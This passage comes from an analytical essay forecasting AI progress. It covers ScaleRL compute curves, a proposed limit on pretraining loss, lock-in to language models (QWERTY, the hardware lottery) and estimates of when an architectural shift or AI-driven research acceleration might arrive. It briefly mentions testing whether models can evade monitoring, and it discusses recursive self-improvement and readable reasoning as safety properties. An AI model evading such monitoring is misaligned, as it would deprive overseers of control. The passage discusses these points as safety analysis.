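The most systematic public study of how RL scales is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues. It used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and its best method is known as ScaleRL. They found that a model's success rate R on problems outside its training set follows an S-shaped curve in the computing power C spent on RL:

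$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. In a hypothetical case where R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1, the success rate is 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Tripling the computing power again would add less than three percentage points.

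A curve fitted to the early part of a 100,000 chip-hour RL run predicted the rest of the run well, so companies can plan large RL runs with some confidence. However, performance levels off at a ceiling. A larger base model and some changes to the method raised this ceiling, while other changes only moved a model towards it faster. A developer who keeps running RL on the same model and problems will eventually get very little for the money, and will then need harder problems or a better predictive model to start from.

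### How much computing power goes to each stage

| System | Date | Computing power for post-training, compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than 100% |

These figures come from the companies themselves, and they don't all count the same things. DeepSeek reported chip-hours. Elon Musk's company xAI showed the comparison for Grok 4 as a bar chart at its launch. Cursor wrote that it had made Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, by running 20 times as much RL as before on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more computing power than pretraining the model.

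Cursor's case is the clearest sign of a shift in training, but the company did not have to pay for its own pretraining, and it specialises in programming, which is unusually well suited to automatic rewards.

The rise in RL spending from 5% to 100% of pretraining spending was also a one-time opportunity. A laboratory that spends 5% as much on RL as on pretraining can increase RL twentyfold while roughly doubling its total budget. Once the two are equal, another twentyfold increase would require the laboratory to find ten times as much money or take it from something else. Progress still did not slow in 2026, and faster pretraining may be part of the reason.

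### The shift has not gone in one direction

Whether reinforcement learning has overtaken prediction depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning was using more computing power than prediction in at least one leading coding model by early 2026. Factors other than better prediction account for roughly half of the gains in ability in open models, and for nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. However, models still learn far more information from prediction than from reinforcement learning, by a factor of at least thousands.

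The dates matter more for a forecast than any of these shares. If training were shifting steadily toward RL, loss would stay flat while scores rose. OpenAI's figures fit that pattern from 2023 to late 2025, but in 2026 loss fell faster than ever. Extrapolating from the earlier figures would have wrongly suggested that pretraining would become a fixed first step that nobody improved. The laboratories seem to work on whichever stage currently offers more improvement for the effort, and gains in one stage make work on the other more productive. So the share of RL could rise for several more years without prediction becoming less important to the result, which fits Pachocki's view.

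None of these measures shows how much of a finished model's behaviour comes from reward. A small amount of training can change what a model tends to do while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

### What a limit on loss would do

Kaplan warns that Pachocki's limit could itself change how models are trained. A lab barred from improving its predictor would still want better products, so it could apply far more RL to a smaller, cheaper base model, or move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Kaplan thinks heavy RL on a weaker base is probably the more dangerous combination.

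Ivanov estimates that if loss stayed fixed and everything else carried on as before, the pace of progress would fall to about half. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people and chips now used for pretraining would be free for other things, and Ivanov presents the estimate as an upper limit. Progress could slow by more than half, though, if RL on an unchanging predictor reaches the kind of ceiling that the ScaleRL study found.

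The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects that ceiling to help little. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because they think a partial limit is better than none, and laboratories could later add limits on other kinds of progress.

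They also worry that laboratories could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so that progress would jump if the limit were ever lifted or broken and the laboratories applied everything at once. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. Their other concern is that loss is easy to manipulate. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a laboratory that switched to predicting several tokens at a time and said it had good technical reasons.

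Kaplan similarly argues that a laboratory could let its measured loss get worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't choose models for their loss. To make a finished model look weaker on benchmarks, the laboratory would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it. He would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the finished model's capability score, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

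A limit on computing power would be simpler to enforce, and laws in California and New York already use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time.

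## How strongly the industry is locked in to language models

Laboratories can move effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning fairly easily, because both stages improve the same model. Giving up text prediction would be much harder. Lock-in occurs when past adoption makes switching to a rival design unattractive, even if the rival could be better. If the AI industry is locked in, language models could stay dominant for years after somebody finds a better design.

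### How a small lead can settle a market

The best-known model of lock-in comes from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers, and each improves as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and take whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. An early version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, has two equally common types of buyer, R and S:

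| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S buyer | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, and r and s are how much each earlier buyer adds to its value. R buyers start out preferring A, and S buyers start out preferring B. They abandon those preferences when the other technology gets far enough ahead:

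$$\text{R buys B if } n_B-n_A>\frac{a_R-b_R}{r},\qquad \text{S buys A if } n_A-n_B>\frac{b_S-a_S}{s}$$

In an invented example, each earlier buyer of a technology adds two points to its value for later buyers. With no earlier buyers, A is worth 20 points to an R buyer and B is worth 15. To an S buyer, B is worth 20 and A is worth 13. An R buyer switches to B once B is three sales ahead, because the six added points outweigh the five-point preference for A. An S buyer switches to A once A is four sales ahead, because the eight added points outweigh the seven-point preference for B. Until one technology reaches that lead, each sale is equally likely to go to A or B and shifts the lead by one. After that, every buyer chooses the leading technology.

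In this example A wins three times in seven, even though B would be the better standard, worth one point more than A to the average buyer. The contest lasts only 12 sales on average, and the result then gets harder to reverse. When A first leads by four, the next S buyer would choose B for a discount of just over one point. After another 100 sales of A, the discount would have to be more than 201 points.

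The model depends on strong assumptions: that buyers cannot wait, that nobody owns the technologies, and that the benefits of adoption grow without limit. If those benefits level off, both technologies can survive. Liebowitz and Margolis add in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the owner of a better technology can pay early buyers to choose it and recover the money later. This objection matters for AI because a few large companies choose the designs, plan years ahead and can afford early losses.

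### What the typewriter keyboard does and doesn't show

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal type bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals then built typewriters without type bars, which removed the original reason for the layout, but by the mid-1890s the industry was standardising on QWERTY.

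David gives three causes. First, a typist's training had to match the machine's layout, so typists who learned the common layout could find work more easily. Second, each new typist and machine made that layout more attractive to others. Third, typists found it hard to unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David thought this had left the world with the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

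Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their popular account, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the problems with the Navy study. The study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 who got more training on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups' progress differently, which cut the QWERTY group's reported gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself. In a more careful government study in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

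Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, defends David by pointing out that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis themselves found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. In an ordinary market, even a small advantage should help a product win, unless something prevents it. Kay also found that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem of 1873.

Neither side's evidence supports its strongest claim. David shows how a keyboard layout can outlast the problem it solved, but not that keeping it does much harm. Liebowitz and Margolis undermine the claim of great harm, but the government study tested people who already knew QWERTY. If their existing skill makes switching not worthwhile, they are locked in, regardless of which layout would be better for a beginner.

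Evidence of serious mistakes is scarce elsewhere too. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets and found none that stayed with an inferior product. So it is safer to ask what switching would cost AI companies than to assume they have chosen badly.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had invented most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does, and the popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were better suited to hand-written rules.

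Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at this kind of multiplication. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Existing hardware can hold back newer ideas too. Capsule networks were an attempt to recognize rotated objects better in images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips, because they use unusual operations. In 2020, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so chip designers had good reason to build for methods that customers already used.

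*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models, warning that chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion. That example now looks weak, because Google released a text diffusion model in 2026 and advertised its speed on existing hardware. The same chips should also suit LeCun's world models and AlphaZero-style agents, which are neural networks that mostly multiply large grids of numbers. The hardware lottery is a bigger problem for Byrnes's forecast, because nobody knows whether the brain's learning algorithm would run well on these chips.

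### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for lock-in in what researchers write about. They started with 1.84 million papers from an online archive, picked out those about AI, and used software to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, is in its standard form

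$$D=\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

where p_i is topic i's share of the research and d_ij is how different topics i and j are. For two completely unrelated topics (d = 1), the index is 0.5 if each has half the research and 0.18 if one has 90%.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, then levelled off from about 2017 and may have started to fall. When Klinger and colleagues compared samples of equal size, papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Those papers also received about twice as many citations as other papers, an average of 26 against 14, and 60% of them had a university co-author. Some of the universities that worked most with companies, including MIT and Stanford, had some of the least diverse research in the study.

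Klinger and colleagues don't claim to show that companies caused the narrowing. Their measure tracks topics, not model designs, and a field could cover many topics with one kind of model. The data end in August 2020, over two years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether language models have since crowded out other work. The study is decent evidence that AI research was settling on deep learning, a category that also includes the main rivals to language models.

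### What could a rival reuse?

In their plan for DeepMind, Shah and colleagues expect present infrastructure and expertise to be less useful under a new paradigm. But Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a laboratory willing to bet on a new design could train it at full scale quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power.

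These claims are easier to judge one asset at a time. The entries below are rough estimates for two designs: LeCun's kind of world model and an agent that learns from rewards without first learning from text.

| Asset | World model trained on video | Agent trained on rewards from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Nearly all | Most, in different proportions |
| Software | Most training software | Most training software and many scored tasks |
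| Staff skills | Most | Most |
| Training data | Little of the text | Almost none at first |
| Benchmarks | Few | Few until it can read the tasks |
| Customers | Few outside robotics | Few until it can follow instructions |

Alexander's argument is strongest for chips. Both designs use much the same kind of hardware as language models, though not always in the same way. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play games against itself and far fewer to train on those games. An agent of this kind might also need many ordinary processors to run simulations. If it learned in the physical world, more chips wouldn't shorten a two-week laboratory test.

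The basic software for training neural networks would work for either design. The software for running the trained model might need more changes, because a planner that tests hundreds of possible actions runs differently from a model that writes one token after another.

Skills are less of a barrier to switching designs than they seem. An engineer who can keep thousands of chips working on one training run would be useful for any large neural network, though expertise in selecting text or writing sample conversations would matter less. Researchers' habits may change more slowly. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that scientists spend years learning established methods, and that reviewers and funders then favour work that uses them. This is plausible, but Mabrok supports it with historical cases rather than measurements, and there are exceptions such as LeCun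 and Silver, who both left large companies to pursue their own designs.

Shah and colleagues have the better argument about training data. Developers have spent years collecting and cleaning text, and they now also have conversations and records of agents' work. A video model could use little of this. It could train on the large supply of internet video, but recordings of robots that include data on their movements are much scarcer. An agent that learned only from rewards would have to generate its own training data, most of it useless at first.

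Building a goal-directed agent from an existing language model would be much cheaper than training one from scratch. This may be the strongest lock-in favouring text prediction. It gives even researchers who want to leave language models behind a good reason to start from one, and every improvement in base models strengthens that reason. The move to agents would then change how models are trained but keep their architecture.

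Benchmarks are a weaker source of lock-in. Most well-known ones require a system to read a task and write an answer. A robot planner can't show progress on them, so its developers have a harder time impressing investors and managers who follow those scores. But researchers can make a new benchmark for far less than it costs to train a large model.

Customers are attached to language more than to the method that produces it. Companies can switch between language models quickly because all of them take text and return text, and they could switch just as easily to a different kind of system that did the same. In David's account, typewriter makers adapted their machines to typists, and AI developers will probably adapt new designs to people who give instructions in words. The easiest way to adapt a world model is to attach a language model to it, which would keep text prediction in the system,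 though perhaps in a smaller role.

Expectations can reinforce this lock-in, because investors who expect language models to win pay for the data centres and research that help those models win. Arthur argued more generally in a 1989 article that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. However, investors have also given LeCun's company enough money to test an idea seriously, though far less than the leading laboratories spend on language models.

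Current investment locks the industry in to large neural networks on AI chips more than to text prediction. Alexander is mostly right about computing power, and Shah and colleagues are mostly right about data and customers. Their disagreement would matter most for a design that needed unusual hardware, which could reuse very little of that investment.

### How the transformer reached the market

The transformer itself took only a few years to replace recurrent networks as the standard design for language. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 as a way to translate text. Recurrent networks read words in order, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which makes much better use of GPUs. Researchers could switch cheaply because they kept their chips, their text and much of their software.

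Google was slower than OpenAI to turn the transformer into a new kind of product. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018. Google added a transformer to its search engine in 2019 and announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. It did not release a chatbot to the general public until 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Showalter and Edelson, in *Captured Innovation*, see this as a common pattern among technology monopolies, which invent important things, then hold them back or tie them to the product that already makes money. Google's existing business was search, and a system that answered questions directly could threaten it. Their earlier example is IBM, whose System/360 computers of 1964 were extremely profitable but made almost all its older machines obsolete. IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., then ruled out announcing any new technology that would take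 up more than 25% of production.

Google may have had other reasons for caution. Early chatbots often made things up, and Google, which people trusted for search results, had more to lose from that than a start-up did. Google also published the design, so it held back products more than knowledge. Showalter and Edelson chose three monopolies that fit their argument, so their cases don't show how often large companies behave this way.

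The same thing could happen to a successor to language models. A leading laboratory might invent one and leave it unused because customers were paying for chat and coding agents. A newcomer could then be the first to sell it. But the large laboratories would still own most of the chips and could catch up once the new design was shown to work, as Google did with chatbots.

### What could break the lock-in

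Falling returns from language models are the most obvious threat to this lock-in, because a laboratory would then have less to lose by trying something else. There was little sign of this in late 2026, when both pretraining and agents were still improving quickly. Even if reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, laboratories would probably go back to improving their base models before trying a different design.

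A cheaper rival would have to save enough to cover the cost of switching. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on training, and switching would cost it $15 billion in new data, duplicated work and lost sales. A design that was 5% cheaper to train would take 30 years to recover that cost, while one that was 50% cheaper would take three. So small advantages like Dvorak's are unlikely to be enough. Most of the large savings so far have also come from changes within language models.

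A rival could also win by doing something that customers clearly want and the established product can't do. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, RCA introduced a VHS machine in 1977 that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. In AI, such a rival might be a system that kept learning on the job for years, as long as developers could not add that ability to a language model.

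Well-funded newcomers have their best chance in markets where language models are weak. Arthur's 1983 paper describes two kinds of cotton-spinning machine that shared the market until the 1920s, one more efficient and the other able to handle a wider range of cotton. A world model could similarly become the standard in robotics while language models kept most office work. Its makers could then use revenue and data from robots to expand into other work. In office work, though, they would face customers who expect to give instructions in words, and rivals whose models had already been trained on most of the written record.

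## Forecasting when a shift would come

Lock-in might last five years or 50. Forecasters mostly estimate when a change might come by extending trends, reasoning from how long the present design has lasted, or asking people to bet.

### What trends can date

Extending a trend works best for the shift in use, which is already under way and fairly easy to measure. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on tasks with checkable answers. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would reach a working month of 170 hours in September 2027, after log₂(170/27), or about 2.7, doublings. They would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028.

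People won't necessarily hand over work that fast. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That is more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, but it is still a small share, and it presumably includes ordinary chat.

The shift in training also shows in the trends. Epoch AI found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best overall fit to three measures of ability. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These trends put the start of the shift in 2024, but they don't show when reward will matter more than prediction, and nobody publishes a figure that would.

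For a shift in architecture, trends are little help. Steady progress in language models can't show when something else will replace them.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb for things with no natural lifespan. (The name comes from a New York restaurant where comedians talked about how long shows would run.) It assumes that today is a random moment in the life of the design. Say the design will last T years in total and has lasted t years so far. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The design lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is at most t/(t + s). So

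$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years})=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

The chance is 50% when s equals t, and 75% when s is a third of t.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the wait for another advance as big as the transformer from the time since the transformer appeared in 2017. Nine years have passed, so the median wait is nine more years, with a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes at least another 81. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

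Alexander lists several other landmarks, and the answer depends heavily on which one starts the clock:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 50% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
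| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 6% |

Lindy's law doesn't determine which row to use. A shift in architecture would end the run of large-scale text prediction. OpenAI's first GPT model dates from 2018, so the 2017 row is about right. Someone could also start from the release of ChatGPT, when text prediction became the design everybody copied, and get 50%.

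A bigger problem is that the law estimates the wait for an equally important advance, which could easily be an addition to the present design. Reasoning models were arguably as big a step as chatbots, but they are still language models. Alexander's list can't show how often an advance replaces the old core, because he included only the ancestors of today's models, all of which survived.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, since the spectacular success of language models prompted the question of how long they will last. Alexander considers another objection, that the easy discoveries come first, and replies that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. But a constant rate implies a different model. If big advances came every nine years on average, however long ago the last one came, the median wait would be 9 × ln 2, or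 6.2 years, with a 25% chance of an advance within 2.6 years. The two models give similar forecasts for the next three years but very different ones for the next 20, so Alexander's 25% estimate is more trustworthy than his median.

### From invention to dominance

A new design also takes time to become dominant. Alexander expects the next one to take less than the five years that passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, because laboratories already have the chips.

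He is probably right about the chips. The largest RoboJEPA run used about one two-hundredth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Closing that gap would take almost four years at the fourfold annual growth of the 2010s and early 2020s, but a leading laboratory could close it in a single run.

But a lack of computing power caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had to find out that predicting text produced general abilities, and then work out the post-training that made a base model pleasant to use. LeCun published his design in 2022, when large data centres already existed, and four years later the robots built on it still fail at most pick-and-place tasks. The results have not convinced anyone to commit a very large number of the available chips to it.

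A two-year lag between invention and dominance seems optimistic but possible. For a new design to dominate by the end of 2030, someone would then have to invent it by the end of 2028. Under Lindy's law, the chance of that is 2/11, or 18%. If half of such advances would replace text prediction instead of adding to it, the chance of a shift in architecture by 2030 is about 9%. Half is a generous guess, because no big advance since 2017 has replaced text prediction.

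The calculation leaves out designs that researchers have already published. With a lag of four or five years after publication, any design that replaces text prediction by 2030 must already be in print. It is hard to rule out that one of them will, since few readers in 2017 would have picked out "Attention Is All You Need", a paper on machine translation, as the future of the industry. A reasonable round estimate of the probability is one in ten.

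### Bets and markets on the transformer

The best-known explicit forecast is a bet between machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the same proposition, stood at 56% at one point and later at 64%. The forecast on a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 72% with 13 forecasters to 90% with 16.

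With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks almost certain to win. The main doubt, which one Manifold user raised early on, is whether a hybrid that combines Mamba with a few attention layers counts as "Transformer-like". The leading companies also don't publish the architecture of their closed models.

Frankle's win would be a weak test of Lindy's law. In mid-2022, when the transformer was five years old, the law implied a 53% chance that it would last until January 2027. The win would be even weaker evidence about the future of text prediction. If Rush had won because of a pure state-space model, the industry would still be predicting text, and a world model that learned from video would not have counted, because the bet was about language benchmarks.

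Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer?* similarly doesn't measure the chance that language models will remain dominant. One copy of the market shows 51% and another shows 44%. A model counts as a transformer only if it passes information between tokens mainly through attention. The market could therefore resolve to "no" if the first AGI were a hybrid language model with mostly Mamba layers, and to "yes" if it were a robot planner built from transformers.

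One Manifold trader sold a bet against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The trader was right about the shift in training.

### What researchers expected

In March 2025, AAAI (2025), a professional association of AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of those surveyed were academics and 53% were from North America.

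The survey covered every current approach to AI, although commentators often cite it as a verdict on language models. Respondents judged whether scaling would be enough to reach general intelligence, not when something else would take over. A respondent could, without contradiction, expect language models to fall short of general intelligence and still dominate the industry for 30 years.

Models have since improved at long-term planning and reasoning, two of the weaknesses the report listed. They have proved famous conjectures and completed tasks that take people a week. They are still weak at continual learning and interaction with the physical world, which the report also listed. Respondents who meant that scaling alone would not be enough can point out that much of the progress since the report came from reinforcement learning, which developers added.

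Researchers have predicted advances in AI much too late. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, a judgement that was out of date little more than a year later.

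Todd's forecasts predicted faster progress than most but were still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, and that most other medians were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

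In making these errors, people mostly underestimated how far the present design could go. Todd predicted in early 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and scaffolding would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. This is a reason to expect use and training to shift faster, and a mild reason to expect the architecture to shift later.

### When AI does the research

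Past intervals between inventions could mislead forecasters badly if AI now does much of the inventing. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

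METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

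Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Because progress also comes from bigger training runs, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour alone would have to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times.

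Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit, because a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where L is research labour and C is computing power for research. To triple the pace with labour alone, L would have to rise 7.4 times. If the company also doubled C, 4.2 times would be enough. With adjustments of this kind, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

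Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have changed quickly. In July, METR (2026) calculated from code output that AI was making Anthropic's researchers somewhat more than twice as productive, and listed several reasons why that figure could be too high. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

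If the search for new designs ran twice as fast, the two years to the end of 2028 would count as four, and the estimated chance of a shift in architecture by 2030 would rise from 9% to 15%. At ten times the speed, it would rise to 34%. That last figure is surely too high, since Cotra's factor of ten applies to labour, and experiments still need chips.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil gives a runaway process of this kind a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2027.

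### A new design, or a better version of this one?

Faster research brings a shift in architecture closer only if some of it goes into other architectures, and at first most of it probably won't. AI does its best work where it can check the result, and a small drop in a language model's loss is among the easiest research results to check. A new design usually starts out worse than the existing one, and researchers can't tell from the first experiments whether it would overtake the existing one at a larger scale. Experiments also compete for the same chips, so a laboratory that tests a new design has to give up small, reliable improvements for a chance at a large one.

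AI agents might bring a shift sooner. Many designs failed partly because nobody wanted to spend a year writing special software for them, and agents can now do that cheaply. A laboratory could have agents go through hundreds of neglected papers and test each idea on a small model. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he would bet that somebody will find a new architecture as much better than the transformer as the transformer was than its predecessor. But Altman was talking about a type of network, and such a network could still predict text.

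Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over the research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel similarly expects superintelligence by 2030 while maintaining that today's models lack basic abilities to learn. On this view, language models would do much of the research that leads to their replacement. The shift in architecture would then come late but quickly, perhaps a year or two after AI took over most research. That would put it around 2029 on Kokotajlo's timeline and probably in the 2040s on Erdil's, unless people find the new design first.

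### What to watch

| Shift | What to measure | Reading in late 2026 | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Time horizons, and how much work agents do without approval | 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | A doubling time of more than a year, or large customers withdrawing agents after accidents, would mean a slower shift |
| Training | Capability scores compared with pretraining loss | Both improving quickly | A year of rising scores with flat loss would mean that reward was taking over |
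| Training | The weakest base model that can still produce a leading agent | Not public | A leading agent from a base model two years old would mean that better prediction had stopped mattering much |
| Architecture | A rival and a language model trained with equal computing power | Mixed results in robotics, nothing comparable in office work | A clear win at two different scales, with a growing gap, would bring the date forward |
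| Architecture | What the leading laboratories use their largest training runs for | Language models | One such run that did not start from text would be the strongest sign of all |
| Architecture | Jobs that last for months | Agents rely on notes | A system that learned on the job, which language models could not match within a year, would bring the date forward |

A clear win for a rival design on the equal-computing test would be the most useful early sign of a shift in architecture, because it could come years before any product. Suppose the chance of a shift by 2030 is 10%, and that such a win in 2027 has a 40% chance if the shift is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. A win would then raise the forecast to 31%, while a year without one would lower it only to 7%.

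Outsiders may also learn of a shift late. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the usual pace, and that the acceleration became clear only when METR included the company's unreleased models. A laboratory that had started training a different kind of system would have even more reason to keep it secret.

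## Why systems built on prediction have seemed relatively safe

Many researchers think language models have a safety advantage that could be lost if another design replaced them, and they usually point to four properties. Language models have concepts like those of the people whose writing they learned from. Base models show no sign of having goals of their own. Models that reason at length mostly do it in words, which people can read. And developers can shape a model's values with text, such as stories or a written description of how the model should behave.

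People who are pessimistic about AI also accept much of this. *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, still describes its pretrained model as harmless and fairly good at understanding human concepts. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and dozens of other researchers, some at leading AI companies, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety.

If the argument is right, these systems lack goals because they are built to predict, and they have the other three properties because they predict human text. A model that predicted video would probably lack most of those three, and AlphaZero has none of the four.

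### Simulators and the characters they simulate

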